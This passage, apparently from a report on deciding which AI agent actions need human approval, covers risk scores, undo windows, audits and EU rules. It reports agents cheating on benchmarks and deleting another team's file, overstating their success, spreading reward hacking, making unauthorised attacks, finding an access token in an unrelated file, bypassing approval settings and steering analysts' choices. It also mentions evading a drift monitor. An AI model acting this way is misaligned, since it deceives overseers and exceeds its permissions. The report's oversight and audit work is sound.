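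The combined rule is more permissive than some published rules. AWS's tiers would require approval for every reply to a customer, and Ghanem's rule would require it for the card refund, because customers can write false requests and the money is hard to get back. For refunds, the firm's own history matters more than the $0.40 estimate, which assumes honest mistakes. If fraudsters learn that the agent pays any $40 claim that matches an order, they will send more of them, and the chance of a wrong payment will rise above one in 100.

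## How does each criterion change over time?

Besides fraud, the small firm's estimates could go out of date if the firm replaces the model, gives the agent a new tool or stops reading its reports. These changes can affect how often the agent makes mistakes or whether anyone can undo its mistakes. Reversibility also changes after the agent acts, since a mistake the firm could undo on Monday may be permanent by Friday.

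### Replacing the model

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents on ordinary tasks. An agent cheats if it satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly, or crosses a boundary while doing it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

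| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The two Gemini 4 models come from the same company and generation, yet one cheated more than twice as often as the other. The small firm can't use these figures to estimate its own chance of a mistake, because the tests measured cheating and didn't cover honest errors such as refunding the wrong Maria Jensen. But the figures suggest that an estimate for one model may be badly wrong for another.

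In the earlier example of deleting customer rows with a good backup, asking for approval cost $2 but was worth only $0.37. If a replacement model were wrong about five and a half times as often, asking would be worth the cost, even though the backup would work as well as before. An increase that large is plausible, since the highest and lowest rates in Gray Swan's test differ by a factor of nearly 80.

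If the agent can reach the backups, however, a new model can change the chance of recovery as well as the chance of a mistake. The PocketOS agent, for example, found its access token in an unrelated file, where another model might never have looked.

A newer model isn't necessarily safer, so a firm can't infer much from a version number. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulated cybersecurity evaluations that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran before the model's release. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. AISI had switched off the filters that would normally block such attacks, so the tests measured what the model would attempt, not how much damage it would do in a finished product. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models in Gray Swan's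 test, though that test measures something different.

### New evidence, new surroundings and new thresholds

The firm may also learn that its estimate was wrong from the start. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents and found that the agent severely overstated its success in about 2% of them. In one, the agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it couldn't convert.

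A firm that counts mistakes by reading its agent's reports would miss cases like this. Suppose the reports show one mistake in 1,000 actions, and the manager then checks 200 actions herself and finds two mistakes. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of finding at least two would be under 2%. She should therefore raise her estimate of the rate well above one in 1,000, even though the agent hasn't changed.

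An agent's surroundings can affect its behaviour too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated even when the record showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. The habit also carried over to new problems. When the agents started these with an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

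If the small firm adds a second agent and lets both read the same work log, it may need new estimates for both, even though neither model has changed. Blocking one agent's bad action may also not be enough if the other agent can still read about it in the log.

The firm can move the threshold even when the score stays the same. Asking the manager about a deletion with no backup is worth $6.80, so if she becomes busier and each request costs $7 of her time instead of $2, the firm can reasonably let the agent stop asking. The deletion is still as dangerous as before, so the firm is accepting more risk, and it shouldn't mistake the change for evidence that the agent has improved.

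### Earned trust or drift?

People tend to give agents more freedom as they get used to them. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, those with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or has to stop.

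Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. There is some evidence that greater trust was justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate doubled on the hardest tasks Anthropic's staff gave it, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

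However, the users with 750 sessions used the agent heavily and may have wanted fewer prompts from the start. The comparison included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so these users had averaged about five sessions a day. Anthropic also acknowledges that part of the increase may come from users finding the setting they prefer, since the product requires approval by default, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

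More interruptions don't necessarily mean users catch more dangerous actions. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of real sessions, found that Claude Code users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and more often corrected the agent after it had finished. A late correction can fix a badly written function, but it wouldn't have helped PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds, unless someone could restore the data.

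The broad permission rules that many users write are harder to defend as a form of supervision. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing shell commands in June 2026, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At that pace every user would have one within a year, so the growth must eventually slow. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

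Whether this is earned trust or drift depends on what the users have checked. Someone who has watched an agent run a project's tests 1,000 times without trouble has good evidence about running tests. If they then allow every Python program, they also allow programs that delete a database, about which they have little or no evidence. Their trust in the routine commands may be earned, but extending it to everything else is drift. The broad rules are also easy to forget. Auto mode suspends them without deleting them, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

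Software can make the same mistake if its rules treat past approvals as evidence of safety. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a system that adjusts a programming agent's autonomy to its user. When a simulated user approved 95% of requests, the system inferred that the user wanted fewer interruptions and stopped asking for approval of low-risk plans. It still asked about security-sensitive files, which limits the damage. But by Anthropic's own count, real users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts in March 2026, and the company gave a figure of 97% in August, so a rule like Hedwig's would reduce supervision of the agent for the typical user.

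An agent can also influence how people judge its work. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code, which the researchers had randomly set to favour particular options. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time. If the small firm's manager nearly always agrees with her agent, she should check how its decisions turned out before giving it more authority.

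Suppliers sometimes widen an agent's authority without the customer noticing. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that Claude sometimes used an automatic reviewer even when the user had chosen "Needs approval". In one case it created an email draft this way without telling the user. Suppliers also change their defaults, as Anthropic did with auto mode, first in Claude Code and later in most of its Claude apps. Customers who had set their own default in Claude Code kept it, so firms have a good reason to choose their settings explicitly.

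### How long an action stays reversible

The chance of recovering from an action usually falls with time. A hosting company may keep deleted data for only 48 hours. A nightly backup made before the mistake eventually expires, and the newer backups all contain the mistake. A customer may open an email before the agent recalls it, or a colleague may build on an edit before the agent reverses it. The firm may also lose its means of recovery, for instance when the only employee who can restore backups leaves.

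A risk score applies to the moment before the agent acts. For reversibility, the firm also has to ask whether someone will notice a mistake before the undo window ends. Suppose mistakes take two days on average to come to light, and a mistake that nobody has noticed is equally likely to surface at any moment, however long it has been hidden. The delay then follows an exponential distribution, and the share of mistakes that surface within w days is

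**1 − e^(−w/2)**

A seven-day window catches 1 − e^(−3.5), or about 97%, of mistakes, and a one-day window catches 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. The table applies this calculation to deleting customer rows. It assumes that the backup works 95% of the time if someone asks for it before the window ends, and otherwise uses the earlier figures.

| Undo window | Mistakes noticed in time | Overall chance of recovery | Value of asking first |
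|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 39% | 37% | $4.27 |
| 2 days | 63% | 60% | $2.73 |
| 7 days | 97% | 92% | $0.56 |
| No limit | 100% | 95% | $0.37 |

If asking costs $2, the agent should ask when the window is shorter than about 2.7 days and otherwise go ahead. Railway's window is 48 hours, so a firm would still want approval there. The backup is equally reliable in every row, so a firm that labelled the deletion "restorable" without recording the time limit would treat all four cases alike.

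The firm also needs time to act. If its contractor takes a day to respond, a seven-day window leaves six usable days, which catches 95% of mistakes, and a one-day window is useless. Under these assumptions, the usable window has to be roughly three times the average delay to catch 95%.

Real delays may follow a different pattern, and the average can then be misleading. Suppose 95% of mistakes surface after half a day on average, while the other 5% surface only at a monthly check 30 days later. The overall average is still about two days. A one-day window would catch 82% of mistakes, far more than before, and a seven-day window would catch 95%. Extending the window to 29 days would add almost nothing. To catch the rest, the firm would have to keep the data for more than 30 days or check more often than once a month. The average also excludes mistakes that nobody has noticed yet, so it probably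 makes detection look faster than it is.

Undo can become less useful as people trust the agent more. When the manager stops approving deletions, she may also stop looking at them afterwards. If the average delay before someone notices a mistake rises from two days to four, the firm will catch only 83% of mistakes within the seven-day undo window. An agent that wrongly reports success could lengthen the delay further. The firm may need a longer window or a faster check once it gives the agent more freedom.

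### Making actions easier to undo

Reversibility can also improve, as it did when Railway extended its 48-hour undo to deletions made through its API. A firm can make similar changes itself, or sometimes have the agent make them during a task.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an automatic approver that runs a command in a sandbox and examines a short report of its effects before deciding whether to allow it. In one test, a user asked for a database update, and the command would also have deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command, but the approver blocked it because the report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB. The block led the agent to back up the database, which couldn't have been restored before, and then run only the part of the command that the user needed. Approval took about three seconds, roughly the same as without the report.

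The improvement lasts only as long as the saved copy. Waghmare and Sufi's software relies on the storage period the firm has declared, but it doesn't keep the copy itself. If someone later shortens that period to save money, the declaration will be wrong until a person corrects it. Waghmare and Sufi's published labels also describe particular versions of the tools, so an update can make a label obsolete.

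Users benefit from seeing what an undo will leave behind. The software in *Task-State Governance* shows a preview before it rolls back a task. The preview lists the steps the software would restore and marks the effects it can't automatically compensate for, such as a completed payment. Without the preview, a user might click "undo", see the old screen return and assume the money had come back too.

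### Rules for extending and withdrawing authority

The simplest rule is to review the agent's authority on fixed dates and end it if nobody renews it. This limits drift, because someone has to reconsider whether a broad rule still makes sense. It is less useful against sudden changes. If reviews are 90 days apart and a supplier changes the model at a random time, the agent will run for 45 days on average before the next review. At 100 actions a day, that is 4,500 actions under an estimate made before the change.

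Re-testing after each change closes most of this gap, as long as the firm knows about the change. The firm doesn't have to repeat every test each time.

| What changed | Re-estimate the chance of a mistake? | Test the undo again? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Yes | Only if the agent can reach the backups |
| The agent's standing instructions | Yes | Only if the agent can reach the backups |
| A tool or its permissions | Yes | Yes |
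| Another agent starts using the same records | Yes | Yes |
| The backup schedule or hosting company | No | Yes |
| Staff check the agent's work less often | Yes, since fewer mistakes come to light | No, but compare the undo window with the new delay |

The first row gives reversibility a practical advantage. By the earlier calculation, the firm would need about 10,000 actions without harm to justify dropping approval for actions that could cause an irreversible $50,000 mistake. If it changes models every few months, it will rarely reach that number before a new model restarts the count. But nine successful test restores remain good evidence after the model changes, as long as the tools, permissions and storage stay the same.

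A third kind of rule responds to the agent's results. Zagarella (2026), in *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, proposes one in which an agent loses authority faster than it gains it. The document is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It is one person's proposal and has no standing as a standard. The rule works as follows:

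1. Someone or something checks the agent's completed work and records a pass or a fail.
2. After a failure, the requirement for that class of action immediately rises by one level, for example from acting alone to drafting an action for a person to confirm.
3. When the share of passes rises above an upper threshold, nothing changes at first.
4. If the share stays above that threshold for a set number of consecutive evaluation periods, the requirement may fall by one level.

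Zagarella argues that missing a dangerous action is usually far worse than a period of unnecessary supervision. The waiting period also keeps a short run of good luck from restoring the agent's freedom. But the draft leaves the thresholds and the waiting period to each firm, and it states the withdrawal rule in two ways that can conflict. One passage requires a higher level of supervision after any failure, while another requires it only when the pass rate falls below a lower threshold. If that threshold were 95%, one failure in 100 checks would trigger the first version but not the second.

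The choice makes a big difference when mistakes are cheap. Suppose the small firm's agent sends 50 replies a day, gets one in 1,000 wrong, and after each failure needs approval until it has sent 1,500 correct replies in a row. It would act alone for about 20 days, then need approval for about 70. During that time the manager would spend $100 a day on approvals, although the mistakes cost an average of $5 a day. The second version with a modest threshold makes more sense for replies. For a deletion that could cost $50,000, one failure is reason enough to stop and investigate. Zagarella does advise matching the waiting period to the severity of a mistake, and warns that a long one makes recovery from a false alarm too slow.

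The firm can also set different rules for who may extend an agent's autonomy and who may withdraw it. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a design for personal agents, lets an agent reduce its own autonomy when uncertainty or risk rises. To exceed the owner's limit, the agent needs permission from the owner or from a policy outside the agent. Ghanem similarly lets only people change the action envelope, while Zagarella's rule could loosen the requirement automatically. For a small firm, the best of these options seems to be withdrawing autonomy automatically and having a person decide on any extension. A mistaken withdrawal only takes up some of the manager's time, but a mistaken extension could go unnoticed until the agent does something serious.

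### A score designed for recalculation

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, combine several of these rules in a system for financial firms. It gives each agent a risk score, monitors the agent's behaviour and suspends it when something important changes. The score is

**R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T**

I is the greatest harm a wrong output could do, from 1 to 10. A is the agent's autonomy, from 1 if a person approves every action to 5 if nobody reviews any. T is the sum of points for the agent's tools, capped at 20: 0.5 for each tool that reads internal data, 1 for each that reads outside data, 2.5 for each that makes reversible changes and 5 for each that makes irreversible changes. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in the top tier, those below 15.2 are in the bottom tier, and the rest are in the middle.

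For the small firm's agent, the five tools give T a value of 18, with reversible draft edits and no other improvements. If I is 6 and the manager approves everything, the score is 10.8, in the bottom tier. If only exceptions go to her for approval, A rises to 4 and the score to 21.6, in the middle tier, where the system requires more evidence before the agent can run. The score is a useful check on drift because it rises as people loosen control.

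None of the score's inputs measures how often the agent is wrong, so replacing GPT-6.2 Astra with Gemini 3.8 Flash would leave the score unchanged. Narayanan and Nagaraj say they prove that a large number of tools can't by itself raise an agent's tier. Their argument works for an agent whose other inputs are low, such as their example with 60 read-only tools and a score of 9.2. But an agent with I = 5 and A = 4 scores 12 before counting tools, and 20 tools that only read internal data would bring it to 16, in the middle tier.

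When the system detects a new model version, it suspends the agent, discards the old record of normal behaviour and requires a new round of tests. A change to the agent's standing instructions has the same effect. For the top tier, the system checks for a new model every hour and for changed instructions at every use. For the bottom tier, it makes both checks weekly, so an agent could run on a new model for up to a week before the system detected it.

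Between such changes, the system looks for drift in the agent's written reasoning:

1. Another model converts the reasoning from each approved test run into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average of these vectors is the baseline. Top-tier agents need at least 500 runs.
2. The system averages the vectors from the latest 100 real runs in the same way.
3. It calculates the drift, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two averages. If they point in the same direction, the drift is 0.
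4. It compares the drift with a threshold that normal variation should rarely exceed, about 5% of the time for top-tier agents.
5. If the drift is up to 1.5 times the threshold, a person reviews a sample of runs while the agent continues. Above that, or if the review takes too long, the system suspends the agent and every other agent that depends on its output.

The two stages are sensible because a false alarm usually leads only to a review. Narayanan and Nagaraj show that a common shortcut for setting the threshold, which splits the 500 test runs into halves and compares them, sets it far too low. An average of 100 real runs varies more than an average of 250 test runs, so the shortcut flagged normal top-tier agents about 90% of the time. Their method instead draws repeated samples of 500 and 100 runs, the same sizes as in the real comparison.

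Narayanan and Nagaraj tested the system only in a simulation with 17 invented agents and artificial vectors. It flagged all seven agents they had added drift to and none of the other ten. But the drift was large, producing values 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold, so the result doesn't show whether the system would detect a gradual change in a real agent. They also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, and that an attacker could cause harm while keeping the drift below the threshold. A single disastrous run would also barely change an average over 100 runs.

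Reversibility affects the score only through the tool weights, which come from a description of each tool. If the small firm's backups stopped working, a deletion tool with a weight of 2.5 would keep that weight, and the drift monitor would detect nothing unusual in the agent's reasoning. The firm would have to schedule its own test restores to discover the failure.

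## What should be recorded and audited?

An audit should find problems such as a backup that has stopped working without anyone noticing. Auditing differs from validation, which tests whether a criterion works, for example whether actions with higher scores do more harm. An audit checks whether people and software applied the criterion as intended and whether its assumptions still hold. A firm can apply a worthless score consistently and have records showing that it did so, while a well-validated score gives little protection if someone raised the threshold without telling anyone.

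### What a decision record needs

An auditor depends on what the firm recorded at the time. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises storing the full context before asking for approval, and logging the reviewer's identity, the operation, the decision, any escalation, and the times of the request and the answer. Those records are enough to audit the reviewer, but auditing the criterion for requiring approval also takes the exact inputs to the call, the versions of the model and the policy, the score or class with its reason, any override, and the outcome.

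Suppose someone emails a small firm under the name Maria Jensen and asks for a $40 refund on a broken lamp. The agent finds the order, but the card given in the email isn't the one used to pay. The firm lets the agent issue small refunds without approval only if the card and amount match an order, so this request goes to the manager.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Action** | Refund $40 for order 8812 to the card ending 4471 |
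| **Origin** | Customer email, 23 November 2026, 09:12 |
| **Versions** | Model: GPT-6.2 Astra. Agent's instructions: 14. Refund tool: 3. Approval policy: 9 |
| **Permission checks** | Amount matches the order. Card does not. Third refund today, limit ten |
| **Risk score** | $0.40 (1 in 100 × $40), below the $5 threshold |
| **Reversibility** | R3, because only the recipient or the bank can return the money |
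| **Gate's decision** | Ask, because the card does not match |
| **Approver** | The manager, asked at 09:14, answered at 09:15. She saw the order, both card endings and the text of the email |
| **Override** | Manager accepted the new card. Reason given: "old card expired" |
| **Outcome** | Paid at 09:15. On 1 December the real Maria Jensen said she had never asked for a refund. The firm did not recover the $40 |

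The gate worked as intended, and the class was right. But nobody compared the sender's address with the one on Maria Jensen's account, and the manager couldn't have, because the request didn't show it. The firm can fix this by adding a check. Without the record, it might have blamed the model or lowered the threshold, and neither would have given the manager the missing address.

The gate should write the record, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it, because agents sometimes misreport what they have done. Staff should add the outcome later as a new entry and leave the original unchanged. The gate should also record actions that went ahead without approval, because they include any it should have held for approval.

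For those actions, the approver is whoever granted the standing permission. AWS advises firms to limit each grant to a specific command, set of inputs or resource, and to make sure they can audit and revoke it. It says firms should never approve all future operations of one type without limits on the inputs. An auditor can list every grant and ask the person who made it whether they still want it.

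### Auditing a risk score

The simplest audit is to have someone rescore a sample of past actions. They should see the same information the gate received, but not its score or the outcome, since a person who knows that a refund went wrong will probably rate it as riskier.

A purely random sample wastes much of this effort, because most actions are far from the threshold. Suppose the gate let 9,950 actions through last quarter because they scored below $5, and the firm rescores 200 of them.

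| Original score | Actions | Scored again | New score above $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $1 | 9,500 | 100 | 0 |
| $1 to $5 | 450 | 100 | 8 |

If the new scores are right, about 36 of the 450 actions near the threshold should have gone to the manager. A random sample of 200 would have included only about nine of those 450, and would have had a roughly even chance of containing no errors. Despite the zero in the first row, up to 3% of the 9,500 actions, or 285, could still be wrong by the earlier formula for a clean record.

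Scoring a case a second time reveals inconsistency, but both scorers may make the same mistake. Planted dangerous cases avoid this problem because the firm knows the right answer. For instance, it can send the gate a request to email the customer list to a stranger, in a copy of the system that can't send real email. Ghanem recommends including matching harmless cases to measure false alarms, keeping the cases secret, and replacing them regularly, since an attacker who learns them can prepare for them.

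A firm can detect a large change in the gate's miss rate with a modest number of planted cases. Suppose the gate normally misses 10% of dangerous cases, and the firm plants 20 such cases each month and investigates if the gate misses five or more. If the miss rate rises to 30%, the firm has about a 76% chance of investigating in the first month. If the rate stays at 10%, it will investigate needlessly in about 4% of months. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take far more cases.

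The firm should also look up the score of every action that caused harm. A single harmful action with a low score may be chance, but several of the same kind probably mean that the estimate for that kind is too low. Checking how often high-scoring actions caused harm is less reliable, because the manager may have refused the bad ones. An auditor who counts only completed actions could then conclude that the scores are too high, so the count needs to include refused actions that would have done damage.

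Finally, someone should review each change to the threshold. Ghanem would record who decided each widening of an action envelope. The entry should also give the reason, because "the manager is too busy" and "the agent makes fewer mistakes" justify different decisions. The firm can then apply the old and new thresholds to last month's records and read the actions that would require approval under only one of them. It should also look for refunds just under the limit, or several refunds on one order, which suggest that somebody has learned how to avoid the approval requirement.

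### Auditing reversibility

A reversibility label makes several factual claims, and the firm can check most of them directly.

| What an R1 label assumes | How to check it |
|---|---|
| A complete copy existed before the action | Open the copy named in the record and compare its time and contents |
| The copy lasts for the whole undo window | Restore from the oldest copy that should still exist |
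| The agent has authority to restore it | Run the undo from the agent's own account, without help |
| The undo finishes in time | Time it from the first report of a mistake to the last restored row |
| Later work survives | Have a colleague change something before the undo |
| No outsider saw the change | Look for messages or automatic processes that it triggered |

For the first check, an auditor can open a random sample of the saved copies, using the reference that Waghmare and Sufi require in each decision record. If all 60 copies in a sample are intact, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all saved copies are defective.

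A detailed log does not guarantee that an action can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi point out that an audit log may preserve the earlier state when the agent has no authority to restore it, or when an outsider has already seen the change.

A single restore drill can test most of the other assumptions. The small firm lets the agent delete 412 customers from a copy of its database. A colleague then registers one of them again, as if that customer had just phoned with an order. Six days later, near the end of the seven-day window, someone reports a mistake and starts a timer. The agent has to restore the other 411 customers without losing the new order or creating a duplicate.

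Suppose the drill recovers all the data but takes 26 hours because the agent's account has lost its permission and the outside contractor has to step in. The deletion is then R3, and the agent should ask before deleting anything until the firm restores the permission and repeats the drill.

The colleague's part in the drill, which is easy to leave out, checks for the damage to later work that Waghmare and Sufi found in their experiments. They didn't test what happens when copies expire or permissions change, so the firm has to check those cases itself.

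### Does the checker share the agent's blind spots?

Many firms use a second model to check the agent. A low miss rate on planted cases is encouraging, but the errors that matter are the ones the agent actually makes, and the checker may be worse at spotting those. Ghanem proposes measuring the difference with a coincident-failure ratio:

**ρ = miss rate on the agent's own errors / miss rate on independently planted errors**

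A ratio of 1 means the checker fails independently of the agent, and a ratio above 1 means the two tend to fail together. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 refund requests and gets 200 wrong. The checker misses 10% of planted errors, so the firm would expect it to miss 20 of the 200. It actually misses 60, or 30%. That is three times the expected number, so the ratio is 3 and the checker has some of the same weaknesses as the agent.

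Ghanem's underlying model explains where the extra errors come from. Let b be the chance that the agent makes an error in a given situation, and t the chance that the checker would miss an error there. Then

**share of actions with a missed error = average b × average t + Cov(b, t)**

The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when the situations that are hard for the agent are also hard for the checker. In the example, the product of the two averages is 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2% of actions. The true figure is 0.6%, so the covariance accounts for the other 0.4%.

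Customers with identical names could produce exactly these numbers:

| Requests | Agent's errors | Errors the checker misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from customers who share a name | 110 | 55 (50%) |
| 9,000 from everyone else | 90 | 5 (about 6%) |

If the firm spreads its planted errors evenly over all requests, only a tenth of them involve shared names, and the checker misses 10% of the planted errors. But more than half of the agent's own errors involve shared names, so the checker misses 30% of the agent's errors.

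This example also shows why the ratio is hard to interpret. Ghanem argues that models with similar training are especially likely to fail together, but here the cause could simply be that shared names are hard for any person or model to handle. Planted errors that are too obvious would also raise the ratio. It helps to calculate the ratio separately for each type of error, as Ghanem advises. Among requests with shared names, the checker misses half of the agent's errors and half of the planted ones, so the ratio is 1. The firm would learn that it has a problem with names, which a better customer search might solve more cheaply than a different checker.

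Estimating the ratio also takes more data than the simple formula suggests. If the checker misses 6 of 20 agent errors and 5 of 50 planted ones, the ratio is 3, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to almost 9. If 2% of its agent's actions are errors, the firm would have to examine about 1,000 actions without relying on the checker to find 20 errors. Ghanem would repeat the measurement whenever either model changes, which is a lot of work for a small firm.

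The firm should always read the ratio alongside the miss rate, because a bad checker can have a good ratio. A checker that misses every error has a ratio of exactly 1. People in Anthropic's experiment missed 86% of the dangerous commands, so a ratio based on that miss rate couldn't exceed about 1.16.

A checker from another company may help, but Ghanem considers the company's name weak evidence of independence, because companies train their models on much of the same public material. The paper cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues of programs written by twelve models. Combining five of them by majority vote gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have produced. A fixed rule, such as checking that the card matches the order, doesn't have a model's tendencies, but it catches only the errors it was written to catch.

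Ghanem's paper is conceptual and includes no new experiment. Its claim that builders, defenders and testers based on similar models fail together is a hypothesis, and the paper doesn't set an acceptable ratio.

### Auditing the people who approve

Ghanem also suggests indicators for human reviewers. The most informative is probably the share of planted faults they catch, tracked over time, because catching faults is what the firm wants from a reviewer. A firm could measure this with its own version of Anthropic's swapped command.

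Another indicator compares how often the reviewer overrides the machine with how often the machine is wrong. It becomes useful once the reviewer has seen several thousand requests, or if the firm plants faulty requests among the real ones. If the agent is wrong once in 1,000 actions and the manager sees 200 requests a year, there is an 82% chance that none of them is wrong, so a perfect reviewer would probably refuse nothing all year. For a small firm, it is therefore too strong to say, as Ghanem does, that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero isn't reviewing.

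Review time is easier to measure. If a deletion takes three minutes to check properly and the manager typically answers in eight seconds, she can't be checking it properly. A long review time is weaker evidence, because she may have been away from her desk. Ghanem compares the median review time with the time available for the decision and looks at how many requests are waiting.

Some of the other indicators require a change in how people work. Reviewers would record their own judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation, so the firm could measure how often the two differ. Reviewers would also occasionally do the task unaided to keep their skills up. The firm would run drills to see how quickly someone can stop the agent.

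Ghanem predicts that when there are many actions, auditing a sample taken within a well-defined action envelope will catch more errors than approving each action. This is plausible, given how quickly reviewers' attention declines, but it is another of the paper's untested hypotheses. Audits find errors only after they happen, so even if the prediction is right, it supports sampling for draft edits much more than for announcements to every customer.

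### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires record-keeping and human oversight mainly for "high-risk" systems. One group is stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The other is AI in certain regulated products. Under a 2026 amendment, these duties apply to the stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

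High-risk systems will have to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must keep any logs it controls for at least six months unless another law says otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says the deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The privacy association IAPP warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that an organisational chart isn't evidence of such oversight. It recommends documenting the named reviewer, what they may decide, what triggers their intervention and where they can escalate a problem.

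The oversight article, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override or reverse its output, stop it safely, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum work. For other systems, the article neither requires a person to approve each action nor specifies which actions should wait for approval. It comes closest to addressing reversibility when it requires that overseers be able to reverse an output, which is of little use after the system has sent an email.

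The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says the ordinary rules for AI systems and models cover them, but calls its thinking on agents preliminary. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, and the Commission's draft guidelines assess complex agentic systems as a whole, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*. The small firm's agent, which maintains customer records and pays refunds, would probably not be high-risk, but it probably would be if the firm also used it to rank job applicants. Since 2 August 2026, separate transparency rules have applied to agents intended to interact with people or generate content.

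Good records may not be enough for an agent whose behaviour changes. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably can't currently meet the Act's requirements. It recommends that providers start by fully inventorying the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that they haven't shown their own records to satisfy any particular legal duty.

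Government guidance comes closer to naming a criterion. Singapore launched its framework for agents in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May, adding material on automation bias and other topics, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework advises requiring approval for actions that are high-stakes or irreversible. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* lists reversibility as one factor in the framework's assessment of overall risk, alongside tolerance for error, access to sensitive data and the complexity of the task. Joint guidance from five countries' cyber agencies, also published in May 2026, instead based approval on impact.

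DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) reports that in November 2026 two of the European Commission's advisory groups called for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. Their advice is not legally binding and concerns whole deployments, so a firm would still have to decide which individual actions need approval.
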